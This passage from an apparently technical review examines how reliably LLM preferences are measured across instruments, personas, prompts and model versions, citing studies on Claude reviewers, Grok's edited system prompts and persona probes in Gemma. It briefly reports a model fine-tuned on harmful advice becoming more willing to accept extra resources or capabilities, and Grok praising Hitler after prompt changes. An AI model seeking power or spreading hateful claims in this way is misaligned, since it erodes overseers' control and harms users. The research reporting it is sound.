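Only the model–outcome and model–instrument–outcome components systematically distinguish one model from another. The model–instrument–outcome component makes up 0.1963 / (0.1963 + 0.0279), or 87.6%, of their sum. The other 12.4% would remain if the instrument changed.

To check whether noise alone could produce the figure, Hung simulated 200 studies in which each model had one fixed profile that determined its answers in all five instruments. The instrument's share averaged 27.8% in these simulations, because some instruments measure a profile less precisely than others. The share was below 36.5% in 95% of the simulations and never exceeded 44.2%. The real figure is far outside this range.

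With $n_i$ instruments and $n_r$ repeats, the generalisability coefficient is

$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_{mo}}{\sigma^2_{mo} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{mio}}{n_i} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{e}}{n_i n_r}} ,$$

where $\sigma^2_{mo}$ is the model–outcome component, $\sigma^2_{mio}$ the model–instrument–outcome component and $\sigma^2_e$ the residual. For five instruments and five repeats, this gives

$$\frac{0.0279}{0.0279 + 0.0393 + 0.0131} \approx 0.348 .$$

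Adding instruments raises the coefficient much faster than adding repeats, because a new instrument reduces both error terms and a new repeat reduces only the last. Ten instruments with five repeats would raise it to 0.516, compared with only 0.378 for five instruments with ten repeats. Even unlimited repeats with five instruments couldn't raise it above 0.42. To reach 0.80, a common standard for decisions about individual cases, a study with five repeats would need about 38 instruments.

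*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports a similar pattern for probes, which are measurements of a model's internal activity. The coefficient was 0.018 with one prompt wrapper (the text around the test items). Adding more items could raise it to at most 0.021, but adding wrappers could raise it to 0.541.

The estimate of 38 instruments is uncertain. When Hung left out one model at a time, the instrument's share ranged from 78.4% to 92.5%. The number of instruments needed depends on the ratio between the two components, so it varies proportionally more than the share does. With unlimited repeats, a coefficient of 0.80 would take 28 instruments at the main estimate, 15 at the lower end of the range and 49 at the upper end.

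### What counts as signal

Hung describes 0.348 as the generalisability of the ranking that a model gives the 15 outcomes. But the numerator contains only a model's departures from the common ranking, so the coefficient measures how well the study distinguishes between models. It would be low for models with nearly identical preferences, however good the instruments were. The five models' profiles, averaged over instruments, are similar and correlate with one another at 0.62 to 0.95.

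If an analyst wants to know how one model ranks the outcomes, the common ranking is part of the signal. The numerator becomes 0.1883 + 0.0279, and the error includes the instrument–outcome component. On the same data, the coefficient is about 0.65 with five instruments, and reaching 0.80 would take about 11. With a single instrument it is only 0.27, so the choice of instrument is a serious problem for this question too.

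The coefficient also depends on whether the analyst wants to generalise to other instruments. Rocha, Holbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond classical metrics*, call a facet random if the conditions in a study represent a larger set, and fixed if the researcher is interested only in those conditions. If the instrument is fixed, the model–instrument–outcome component moves from the error to the signal. For one instrument with five repeats, the coefficient then rises from 0.10 to 0.77 on average. Researchers who check their results only by repeating their own questions could therefore find stable differences between models that another instrument wouldn't reproduce.

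Hung also estimates that a study with one instrument captures about a twentieth of the variance in the profile it reports. This assumes each question is asked once. Mikaelson and colleagues asked each question 50 times, which raises the coefficient to about 0.12. Either way, an analyst who gives each model version one row should fill it from several instruments or name the instrument in the label.

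### Which instruments and outcomes agree

Averaged over all eight models, the outcome scores from forced choice and self-prediction correlated at 0.99, and those from the two ramps at 0.86. But forced choice correlated at only 0.01 with the numeric ramp and −0.29 with the verbal one. The five instruments therefore behave more like three, at least for the average ranking. These correlations don't measure whether the related instruments also agree on how the models differ. If they do, adding near-copies of existing instruments would help less than the estimate of 38 implies.

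Hung expected every correlation to be positive and considers two explanations for the negative ones. Either the instruments really do give conflicting results, or the verbal ramp has an error in its direction, which is possible because Hung had to write new wording for its favourable outcomes. An error across the whole scale is unlikely, because the verbal ramp would then also conflict with the numeric one. An error limited to favourable outcomes, such as free time, is still possible.

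The results may disagree partly because the instruments measure different things. A ramp gives the model the goal of scoring points, then measures how bad a penalty has to be before the model gives up some of them. The result depends on how closely the model follows instructions and how it interprets "the longest shutdown imaginable". Forced choice involves no points and no scale of severity.

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of eliciting values across 35 model configurations and also found that agreement depends on how closely related the tasks are. A model's value profile carried over fairly well from ratings to choices between conflicting values, but less well to values inferred from its free-form writing.

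Hung also calculated a separate coefficient for each outcome. Human oversight had the highest, at 0.894, followed by criticism (0.769) and the properties of a successor model (0.746). Hung takes the oversight result to mean that another instrument would reproduce the models' differences on that outcome. But 0.894 is the coefficient for an average over five instruments, and for a single instrument with five repeats it is about 0.63. The 0.894 figure is also probably too high, because it is the highest of 15 estimates from only five models.

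The coefficient was zero for weight deletion, reduced computing power, leaving a distressing conversation and memory between conversations. Models can give different answers even when the coefficient is zero. Weight deletion, for example, had the largest model–instrument component of any outcome, so the models differed a great deal within each instrument, but their order was not consistent across instruments.

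### Two models with the same base weights

Hung included Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Nous Research's Hermes 3 because both are assistants made by post-training the same base weights. Mazeika and colleagues had suggested that the preferences of large models converge because their pre-training data overlaps. Llama and Hermes share all of their pre-training, so if pre-training determined their preferences, their profiles should be very similar.

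Llama and Hermes had a correlation of only 0.05. Llama agreed much more closely with DeepSeek (0.60), GLM (0.58) and GPT (0.57), which are built on different weights. This fits Hung's prediction that preferences come mainly from post-training, but the evidence is weak. Only 37.1% of Hermes's answers were usable, and its profile had a correlation of at most 0.26 with any other model's. Noise could explain all of these low correlations. Even with good data, a correlation over 15 outcomes is imprecise. If the outcomes were a random sample, the 95% interval around 0.05 would run from roughly −0.5 to 0.5.

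A firm result would count against giving one row to all models built on the same base. It wouldn't count against treating the weights as the actor, because post-training changes the weights, so Llama and Hermes would have separate rows anyway. It also couldn't show whether the actor is the weights or the persona, because post-training also gives each model its own default assistant.

### Missing models and untested conditions

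The analysis requires a score in every cell of the table, and 158 of the 3,000 were missing, so Hung dropped the three models with gaps: Hermes, Claude Opus 4.8 and Llama. Hermes was missing 30.4% of its scores, often because its answers ran past the length limit. Claude was missing 10.4%, and Llama only about five of its 375. The main results therefore cover only GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and don't measure how stable Claude's preferences are.

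Claude refused 18.4% of the questions, and all of its usable answers to the exchange-rate questions were zero, which left no profile to analyse. Gemini answered zero to 96% of the exchange-rate questions but stayed in the analysis. Standardising its scores gave the few exceptions the same spread as another model's full range of answers, which may have inflated the instrument's share. This can't fully explain the high share, because it stayed between 81.3% and 93.4% when Hung left out one instrument at a time.

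Hung used only one wording per instrument, so the results can't separate the effect of the format from that of its particular wording or scoring rule. Hung also kept persona and deployment context fixed, while Trhlik and colleagues varied the context within one kind of question. Neither study can show whether a new instrument changes a model's position more than a new persona or context does.

### Personas compared with the rest of the prompt

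Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, varied the persona and the question together. They gave two personality questionnaires to 13 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They combined five personas with five versions each of the persona wording, instructions, item wording and answer symbols (such as 1–5 or A–E), making 3,125 prompts per item for each model.

The distance between two sets of answer probabilities is the average number of steps that probability must move along the five-point scale to turn one set into the other. Moving all the probability from "agree" to "strongly agree" would be a distance of 1. On the Big Five Inventory, the longer questionnaire, prompts meant to be equivalent produced answers that differed by half a step to a full step. In most models, changing the instructions or the answer symbols had a larger effect than rewording the persona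 or the item.

To compare these artifacts with the personas, Schwager and colleagues calculated

$$\text{artifact share} = \frac{\text{variation due to the four other components}}{\text{variation due to these and the persona}} .$$

The share exceeded 50% for many items, even in the largest models. However, the formula compares the sum of four components with the persona alone. If each of the four explained half as much as the persona, the share would be 67%, although the persona would still be the strongest single influence.

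The persona's share was much higher, at about 90%, in the audit by Bućan and colleagues, who used personas from across the political range and averaged across 70 statements. Schwager and colleagues analysed one item at a time and used short everyday biographies, such as that of a 28-year-old who likes yoga and late-night coding. Such a biography has little bearing on how a model should answer many personality items. Schwager's models were also small, and the persona's influence grew with model size, so the result may not hold for the much larger models in Hung's study.

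### Safety scores across scaffolds

A low generalisability coefficient can also arise when the tests measure different things. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, covering social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy. The models answered either directly or through one of three scaffolds, which are programs that add steps such as a second call to criticise the first answer. The coefficient for a combined safety score was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. Hung's 0.348 may be similarly imprecise, since it also rests on a handful of models and has no reported interval.

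The interaction between model and benchmark was the largest source of random variance, at 58.8%. Some of this is expected, because a model can be truthful and still sycophantic. The low coefficient is therefore a reason not to reduce safety to one number, but it doesn't show that each benchmark is unreliable. Gringras projects that using 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds would raise the coefficient to 0.51.

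The type of scaffold accounted for only 0.5% of the variation in individual results, compared with 15.1% for the benchmark, but its effects on particular models were sometimes large and in opposite directions. The map-reduce scaffold splits a question into parts, sends them to separate calls and combines the replies. On the sycophancy questions, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 percentage points and raised Llama 4 Maverick's by 18.8.

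Map-reduce also changed the question format, because most of the separate calls received their part of the question without the answer options. Gringras separately compared multiple-choice and open versions of the same questions. The format changed scores by about 5 to 20 points on three of the tested benchmarks, though the two versions also used different scoring methods. An analyst who compares a model's choices inside and outside a scaffold therefore has to check that the model saw the same question both times.

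## Version changes and prompt changes compared directly

A model's choices may differ more between successive versions than between prompts given to the same version. Guo (2026) tested this in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* with successive versions from three companies. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, gave 82% of a sample of conference papers a rating in favour of acceptance. Opus 5.5, released in September, did so for 12%. Changing the prompt affected each version's ratings much less. Grok, xAI's chatbot, seems to be an example of the opposite, because its political answers changed in 2025 as xAI repeatedly edited its system prompt.

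### Five versions of Claude Opus as reviewers

Guo had the models review submissions to ICLR 2027, a machine learning conference, in November 2026. The conference had not yet made its decisions, so they could not have been in any model's training data. Each model read the main text of a paper, filled in the conference's review form and rated the paper from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance). The accept share is the percentage of papers that a model rated 3 or 4. Guo then asked the model to estimate each paper's percentile among all submissions.

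The table shows results for the main sample of 24 papers. Guo left out reviews of papers that a model seemed to recognise, so Opus 4.6 has results for only 22 papers.

| Version | Accept share | Change from previous version (points) | Papers that moved down / up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 82% | – | – |
| Opus 4.7 | 46% | −36 | 8 / 0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 54% | +8 | 1 / 3 |
| Opus 5 | 17% | −38 | 9 / 0 |
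| Opus 5.5 | 12% | −4 | 2 / 1 |

Human reviewers favoured acceptance in 31% of their ratings for these papers, so Opus went from much more lenient than the humans to stricter. Google's models changed similarly, from 79% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 8% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. None of OpenAI's models exceeded 29%.

Chance can't explain the drop. Of the 22 papers that both Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 rated, 15 fell below the acceptance threshold and none rose above it, while rerunning either version moved only one paper across it. The Gemini models' ratings varied more, with five and three papers crossing the threshold in reruns, but the version change moved 17 papers, all of them down. Guo also preregistered a test on randomly drawn submissions. On 183 of these, the accept share fell from 62% under Opus 4.6 to 10% under Opus 5.5, and no paper moved up.

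Other models and tasks show drift too. *The Moving Target* evaluates three successive generations of each of the open models Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma on five trustworthiness benchmarks. Scores differed between neighbouring generations by much more than chance would produce.

### Three changes to the prompt

Guo's main prompt contained a warning that most submissions are rejected and that the model should neither inflate nor deflate its scores. The first change removed this warning. The second replaced it with a statement that about 30% of submissions are accepted and an instruction to give roughly the top 30% a 3 or a 4. The third kept the warning but replaced the system prompt of Claude Code, the Anthropic program used to run the Claude models, with "You are a helpful assistant."

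| Prompt | Opus 4.6 | Opus 5.5 | Gap on the same papers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main prompt | 82% | 12% | 68 |
| No warning | 95% | 21% | 74 |
| Stated acceptance rate | 92% | 12% | 79 |
| One-line system prompt | 57% | 12% | 43 |

No prompt change moved either version more than 25 points from its result under the main prompt. However, the most lenient and strictest prompts were 38 points apart for Opus 4.6, which is close to the smallest gap between the versions. If we treat the eight accept shares as scores, the version accounts for about 90% of the variation, the prompt for 6% and their interaction for 4%. As in the political audits, these percentages would have been different if Guo had chosen other prompts.

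Stating the acceptance rate didn't bring either version closer to 30%. Opus 4.6 moved further away, but only because the statement replaced the warning. Compared with the prompt that had neither, the statement lowered the accept share by 3 points for Opus 4.6 and 9 points for Opus 5.5.

The one-line system prompt lowered Opus 4.6's share of papers above the threshold by 25 points, from 82% to 57%, but left all 24 of Opus 5.5's ratings unchanged. Testing the prompt on one version would therefore not have predicted its effect on the other. However, the evidence that the prompt affects the two versions differently is weaker than it looks, because Opus 5.5 had only three papers above the threshold and little room to fall. Opus 4.6's drop is a shift of about 1.2 in log odds. An equal shift would have taken Opus 5.5 from 12% to 4%, or from three papers to one, a difference of about two papers from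 the actual result.

### Swapping the critiques

A later version could give lower ratings because it writes harsher critiques or because it draws harsher conclusions from the same critique. To separate these explanations, Guo removed the scores and any mention of acceptance from the reviews, then had both versions rate both sets of critiques without seeing the papers. The table gives the share of 79 papers accepted in each case. The two approximate figures are calculated from averages that Guo published.

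| Critique written by | Rated by Opus 4.6 | Rated by Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 28% | about 49% |
| Opus 5.5 | about 0% | 7% |

Replacing the earlier version's critiques with the later version's lowered the accept share by 35 points, averaged over the two raters. But Opus 5.5 was on average 14 points more lenient than the other rater when both were given the same critique.

The rest of the gap comes from how the versions rated the papers themselves. In its original reviews, Opus 4.6 placed 65% of these papers on the accept side, 37 points more than when it rated its own critiques. For Opus 5.5, the two figures were 14% and 7%, a difference of only 7 points. The later version thus lost 30 points of generosity, and the three parts add up to the whole gap:

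$$-35 + 14 - 30 = -51 .$$

The critiques had the same effect when an outside model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, rated them, so the versions weren't just reacting to their own style. When another model rewrote the critiques in neutral language, 24 points of the 35-point effect remained, so most of the effect comes from the technical criticisms. After the rewrite, Opus 5.5's critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6's.

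Which version rates more strictly depends on the instrument. For 22 of the papers, Guo showed the raters the paper along with the critique, and Opus 5.5 became the stricter rater by 14 points. Swapping the critiques still had a 36-point effect.

### Level and order

The accept share measures the level of a version's ratings, but a version can lower all its ratings and still rank the papers in the same order. On another 57 papers, Opus 5.5's accept share was 44 points below Opus 4.6's, yet the two versions' percentiles for the papers had a rank correlation of 0.73.

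Two small changes can combine to produce such a large drop. Opus 4.6 gave a 3 to papers it placed above about the 42nd percentile, while Opus 5.5 gave a 3 to those it placed above about the 52nd. Opus 5.5 also placed the typical paper in the main sample 10 percentile points lower. Suppose Opus 4.6 places four papers at 75, 65, 55 and 45, so all four pass its threshold. If Opus 5.5 places them at 65, 55, 45 and 35, only two pass, even though their order is the same. The two Gemini models had nearly equal thresholds, so their drop came almost entirely from lower placement.

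A correlation of 0.73 also allows for some real change in the order. Two runs of the same version correlated at 0.94 for Opus 4.6 and 0.87 for Opus 5.5. Correcting for this noise raises the correlation between the versions to about 0.81, which is still lower than the 0.96 that Trhlik and colleagues found between writing tasks. However, conference papers are harder to rank consistently than the widely differing outcomes in that study.

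A shift in level is easier to correct than a change in order. With the original ratings, the two versions' decisions matched on only 32 of 56 papers. When Guo instead counted each version's own top 30% as accepted, they matched on about 46, compared with 32 expected from two random selections of that size. This correction works like an anchor in scaling, but it also removes any real change in the papers' judged quality.

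The ranking of papers can also change while the share accepted stays the same. Between GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna, two of OpenAI's models, no paper in the main sample crossed the threshold, but the papers' percentiles under the two models correlated at only 0.10. With 24 papers, the 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.5, so the true correlation could be moderate. Even so, accept shares alone would have shown no change.

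### How far the reviewing result carries over

Guo's prompt changes were mild. The model had the role of an experienced ICLR reviewer in every condition, and no prompt told it to be generous or severe or gave it a character with convictions. The experiment therefore shows that an update can matter more than ordinary differences in wording or software, but not that it matters more than a persona.

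A paper's rating is also more a judgement of quality than a preference. A version that finds more real flaws should give lower ratings even if it values the same things in a paper. GPT-6.1 Sol checked the listed weaknesses against the text of 30 papers and found support for 87% of Opus 4.6's and 83% of Opus 5.5's. Since Opus 5.5 listed more than twice as many weaknesses, it probably found about twice as many real ones. Better fault-finding could explain part of the drop in ratings. There is no similar check on whether a newer version has become more accurate when it chooses between saving lives in two countries.

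The size of the drop also depends on the papers. On 21 papers from the previous year's conference that neither version flagged as recognised, the gap between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 was only 14 points. Both versions gave the older papers lower percentiles, so many fell below even Opus 4.6's low threshold. The 68-point drop in accept share after the update therefore holds only for a particular set of papers.

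### Grok's edited prompts

In May 2025, an xAI employee changed the prompt of Grok's reply bot on the social network X without permission, and the bot began repeating claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. According to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*, xAI responded by publishing its system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The public repository contains prompts for both the chat assistant and the bot on X.

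xAI changed the prompts several times that summer. Over the weekend of 4 July, as Czopek (2025) reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, it told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims that it could support. The new prompt also told Grok to assume that some information from the media is biased, according to Fortune (2025). A few days later Grok praised Adolf Hitler, and xAI temporarily withdrew the permission to be politically incorrect. New instructions on 11 July told Grok not to trust the mainstream media blindly, and on 15 July xAI restored the permission.

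The New York Times measured the effect of these edits with 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* explains that the reporters sent the questions through xAI's API with system prompts from different dates. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, for example, Grok declined to answer under the May prompt but named the left under the 6 July prompt.

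By 11 July, more than half of Grok's answers had moved to the right, mostly on government and the economy, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). About a third had moved to the left, mainly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. An overall average would have hidden part of this movement.

The counts don't show how far each answer moved, and they are weaker evidence of an overall rightward shift than they may seem. Suppose 22 answers moved right and 14 moved left. If each answer had been equally likely to move either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in four. The difference between economic and social questions is harder to explain by chance.

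### Whether Grok's weights stayed the same

Sending old prompts to one fixed model would isolate the effect of the prompt, and the Times test came close to this. But The Decoder doesn't name the model behind the interface or say whether every test used the same weights, so the weights may have differed. The public chatbot's weights did change. Czopek notes that Grok 4 replaced Grok 3 on 9 July, between two of the prompts that the Times tested. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* adds that the two models had different prompts that month. Any change a user noticed between 6 and 11 July could therefore have come from the new prompt, the new weights or both.

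Grok's answers could also depend on what it found online. Willison (2025), citing xAI's statement, reports that Grok 4 sometimes searched for the views of xAI or Musk when users asked what it thought. xAI then added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on its own analysis.

The public record of the prompts is incomplete as well. After the July incident, xAI blamed an instruction that praised Grok for not being afraid to offend people. Willison notes in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line doesn't appear in the published prompt history, which xAI updated by hand. A test that relies on the published prompts may therefore omit the most important instruction.

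The best evidence that the prompt alone can shift the answers comes from an edit that researchers made themselves. In *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett (2025) compared Grok 4 under its published prompt with Grok 4 under a version biased towards a conservative Christian worldview. They asked five general questions about society and ideology and converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. They then compared the averages of the two sets, and shuffled answers between the sets to see how large a difference chance would produce.

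The test detected a difference in all 37 comparisons with the biased prompt and in none of the 13 comparisons with an unchanged prompt. The second result makes it unlikely that an unannounced update caused the differences. But the method can react even to typing errors in a system prompt, so a perfect detection rate doesn't mean the political shift was large.

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) also found large changes between Grok versions. It used the same conversations about abortion with Grok 3 in February and Grok 4.3 in July. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its answers to the first test question, while Grok 4.3 did so for 34% of the users who presented themselves as strongly liberal. The content of the answers also changed, but the test can't show whether xAI intended this. xAI has withdrawn Grok 3, so nobody can repeat the comparison under other prompts.

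### Moral values across released versions

Naser's *Tracing moral value drift across large language model generations and their societal implications* (2026), published in *Technology in Society*, is the broadest comparison of moral values across model versions, covering the released editions of 14 models. Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) lists it among several drift studies that don't state how small a change they could detect. That limit matters because a model can answer the same question differently each time. In an earlier study that Kaplan cites, two OpenAI models gave different answers in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases when asked again.

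Unlike studies that find drift in moral values, *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines* (Oliver, Crawley and colleagues, 2026) found mostly stable moral profiles, both within and across models, in tests on six platforms. By contrast, *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that each provider's larger and more capable models were further from the human average. If a provider's newer models were also larger, this pattern would look like drift, so it can't isolate the effect of an update.

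Kaplan also describes a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed, though the model's name was the same.

### When each change is larger

In Guo's data, the version mattered more than the prompt when the versions were several releases apart and the prompts differed only in wording or software. This doesn't hold for every update between consecutive generations. Of eleven such updates from the three companies, six lowered the accept share by 25 to 71 points, and the other five changed it by 12 points or less. A new system prompt changed Opus 4.6's accept share by 25 points, more than any of those five updates did.

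Prompts that assign a viewpoint can have a much larger effect, as the radical personas did in the audit by Bućan and colleagues. Grok's prompts fall somewhere in between. They included instructions about which sources to distrust and which kinds of claims to allow. Both instructions bear directly on political questions, though neither gave Grok a political character.

Putting examples in a prompt can affect a model's choices much less than training it on such examples. Kaplan trained the small open model Qwen3.5-9B on subtly harmful medical advice and then offered it chances to gain extra resources or capabilities. The model declined 12 to 43 percentage points less often than after training on correct advice, depending on whether it reasoned first. When Kaplan instead put examples of the advice in the prompt, the rates of declining with harmful and correct examples differed by only 0.9 points,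 which is within the noise. This may be partly because a prompt has room for only a fraction of the 6,000 questions in the training set.

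## Seven personas on one set of weights

Almost all the studies so far inferred preferences from a model's answers alone. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, also examined the internal activity behind the answers. They gave one set of weights seven personas, including the default assistant, and fitted separate utilities to each. These utilities had little in common across personas. But a pattern of activity that tracked the assistant's preferences also carried some information about the other personas' preferences, so the seven may share some of the internal processes behind their choices.

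### Seven lists of utilities

Gilg and colleagues showed Google's Gemma 3 27B two tasks at a time and told it to choose one. The tasks came from five public collections and included everyday requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. For each persona, the researchers fitted a Thurstonian model to the choices among the same 6,000 tasks.

They wanted personas with clearly different preferences, so they tried 15 persona prompts on 500 tasks, grouped the personas with similar utilities and kept one per group. For one group they used Aura, Chalmers's name for the seemingly conscious characters that some users report meeting in long conversations.

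| Persona | What the prompt describes | One of its three favourite tasks | One of its three least favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default assistant | (no prompt) | A comic story set in a TV series | Falsely marketing herbal supplements |
| Aura | An AI with an inner life | "Can stagnation be good?" | A data table of AI companies |
| Mathematician | A love of proofs and definite answers | A collision between two steel balls | A story about a dog and a cat |
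| Strategist | A hunger for influence and control | A game with two boxes | A plan for a healthy diet |
| Contrarian | A taste for what nobody else would pick | A cube spinning at 8 billion rpm | Three tips for staying organized |
| Slacker | An aversion to effort | True or false: sharks are mammals | Hijacking accounts with leaked data |
| Evil | Cruelty for its own sake | Fictional documents and messages | Three types of renewable energy |

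The highest correlation between two personas' utilities was 0.51, for the mathematician and the strategist, and the lowest was −0.27, for the slacker and the evil persona. The evil persona was the only one whose utilities correlated negatively with the assistant's, at −0.146. These correlations are low partly because the researchers chose personas that differed and the prompts describe which tasks each character likes.

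The correlation of −0.146 between the assistant's and the evil persona's utilities is far too strong to be noise, since its standard error with 1,000 tasks would be about 0.03. In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report on the project, Gilg remeasured the default assistant's utilities three times, and they correlated with the original ones at 0.94. If the utilities are normally distributed, two such measurements rank a random pair of tasks the same way about 89% of the time. The assistant and the evil persona agree on about 45% of pairs, slightly below the 50% expected from two unrelated lists. An analyst who saw only the choices would have no reason to put both in one row.

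### How a probe reads a preference

Gemma processes text in 62 layers. After each layer, every piece of the text has its own list of 5,376 numbers, called activations. A *linear probe* is a formula that predicts something, here a task's utility, from a weighted sum of these numbers:

$$\hat u = w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2 + \dots + w_{5376} h_{5376} + b .$$

The $h$ values are the activations. The researchers fit the $w$ values and the constant $b$, which are part of the probe rather than the network, to tasks with known utilities. The $w$ values define a direction in a 5,376-dimensional space, and a task scores high if its activations lie far along that direction.

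To train the probe, Gilg and colleagues gave the default assistant one task at a time and recorded the activations at the end of the user's message. The probe's predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at more than 0.8 on tasks left out of training.

A probe can predict choices well without finding anything like a preference. If the assistant likes mathematics, a probe that only recognizes mathematics will predict many of its choices. As a control, the researchers trained a second probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate program that turns text into numbers representing its meaning. This probe predicted the utilities less well than the probe on Gemma's activations, especially for topics left out of training.

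The encoder is an imperfect control. The researchers trained its probe on the same utilities, so it may have picked up some evaluation along with the description. When both probes read only the user's message, the encoder's probe separated harmful requests from harmless ones better.

A stronger test keeps the task fixed and changes the persona. Gilg and colleagues wrote ten-sentence biographies in two versions that differed in one sentence, such as whether the character finds TED talks on AI fascinating or dull. In 36 of 40 comparisons, the probe identified the relevant task from a set of 50. The tasks were the same in both versions, so their topics can't explain the change. Both versions mention the topic, so the probe must be detecting more than a match between the biography and the task.

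### From the assistant to the evil persona

The researchers then applied the assistant's probe, without retraining it, to activations recorded under the evil prompt. Its predictions correlated with the evil persona's utilities at 0.243. If the probe had only reproduced the assistant's utilities, the correlation would have been −0.146, so its scores partly followed the change of persona.

The effect is real but small. Under the same assumption of normality, a correlation of 0.243 means the probe would pick the evil persona's preferred task from a random pair about 58% of the time, compared with about 81% for the assistant. Copying the assistant's list is also an easy baseline to beat when the two lists are opposed. Reversing the assistant's list would give a correlation of +0.146, although this requires knowing in advance that the persona is opposed to the assistant.

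A probe trained on any one of the seven personas predicted each of the others better than copying did, with an average correlation of about 0.44. Within a pair, the correlation often depended on which persona the probe was trained on, with the largest difference, 0.45, between the evil persona and the mathematician. The slacker's probe was the best at predicting its own persona and the worst at predicting the others, perhaps because it relied on signs of effort that matter little to them. With 2,000 training tasks in total, the average correlation for a new persona rose from 0.49 when the probe was trained on one persona to 0.71 when it was trained on four.

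The result for the evil persona also depended on the set-up. In Gilg's earlier report, the assistant's probe correlated at −0.16 with the utilities of the same character, Damien Kross. The two set-ups differed in several ways, including the number of tasks and where the probe read the activations, so the cause of the reversal is unclear.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* now makes a weaker main claim, which fits its numbers better than the earlier one did. An earlier abstract, on the website of the machine learning conference ICML, described the preference representation as "largely shared across personas". The October 2026 revision reports that only "some preference information" transfers between the prompted personas tested.

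It also fits the results for personas created by training. Gilg and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-122B, to be a sadist. The assistant's probe then correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe correlated at 0.05 with the assistant's. However, transfer did survive training in Llama 3.1 8B models that other researchers had trained to play characters. The original assistant's probe beat copying for every character, including a malicious one (0.25 against −0.14), though these results use the best layer for each. The Qwen test differed in model size, training and persona, so any of these could explain the lack of transfer.

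### Pushing the choice

A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. To test this, researchers can *steer* the model by adding the probe's direction to the activations while the model runs:

$$h' = h + c\,N\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert} .$$

Here $N$ is the average length of the activation vectors at that layer, and $c$ sets the strength and sign of the push. With $c$ at 0.06, the push is 6% of $N$. Gilg and colleagues added the direction to the words of one task and subtracted it from the words of the other.

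Across the six prompted personas, reversing the push moved the share of choices for a given task from about 5% to about 95% on average. The evil persona even chose a harmless task over a harmful one when the push favoured the harmless one. Pushing only one of the two tasks had a weaker effect and moved the evil persona's choices from 26% to 72%. The researchers chose the strongest push after seeing the results, so the exact range is exploratory.

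The large swing is weaker evidence for shared preferences than it seems, because steering overrides a persona's own evaluation instead of measuring it. If each persona evaluated tasks with separate mechanisms but passed the result to a common final step, steering at that step would work equally well for all of them. The result shows that the personas share some route from evaluation to choice.

Successful steering also doesn't confirm the probe's predictions. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) found in three models that the direction that best detected truthfulness or sentiment was not the one that best steered it. Gilg and colleagues used a probe from layer 32 to predict utilities across personas and one from layer 23 to steer. The choice of layer matters a great deal for steering. In the earlier report, steering with a probe from layer 31 moved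 choices by only about 17 percentage points, even though the model was already undecided on the pairs tested.

The network doesn't depend on this direction either. When Gilg and colleagues removed it from the activations, 98–99% of Gemma's choices stayed the same, compared with 75–96% when they removed a random direction. They suggest that the model can do without this direction because many others also contribute to a choice. In Qwen3.5-122B, a probe predicted utilities even better than in Gemma, but steering changed choices by only 6 percentage points in a pilot with ten pairs of tasks.

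### One machinery for many actors

Gilg and colleagues conclude that personas express different preferences but share some of the underlying representations, though they call the picture "not yet conclusive". On this reading, the model rates a phishing email on the same internal scale as both the assistant and the evil persona, but the active persona determines whether the email scores low or high.

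Under the default assistant, Gemma's probe scored harmless requests higher than harmful ones. Under the evil prompt, the order reversed when the probe read the end of the model's reply. At the end of the user's message, the gap only narrowed, as it did at both positions in Qwen. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) similarly reports that information a model represents as factual at the start of a conversation can later be represented as non-factual.

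*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) suggests that personas largely share circuitry and that a few directions adjust how it operates. The paper considers three candidates for what counts as an individual mind. The first is a single model's processing of a single conversation, whatever the persona. The second is the part of that conversation governed by one persona. The third is the set of mechanisms in a model that are active under a given persona, across all its conversations. The third is closest to a row in a table of forced choices, and to the model-persona pairs in *EigenBench*.

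Shared circuits don't justify merging two personas' rows, because a position summarizes choices. The assistant and the evil persona choose differently whether or not the same circuits produce their choices. Shared circuits could help an analyst predict a persona's choices without collecting them, but at a correlation of 0.243 the predictions would be poor.

### The search for an agent behind the personas

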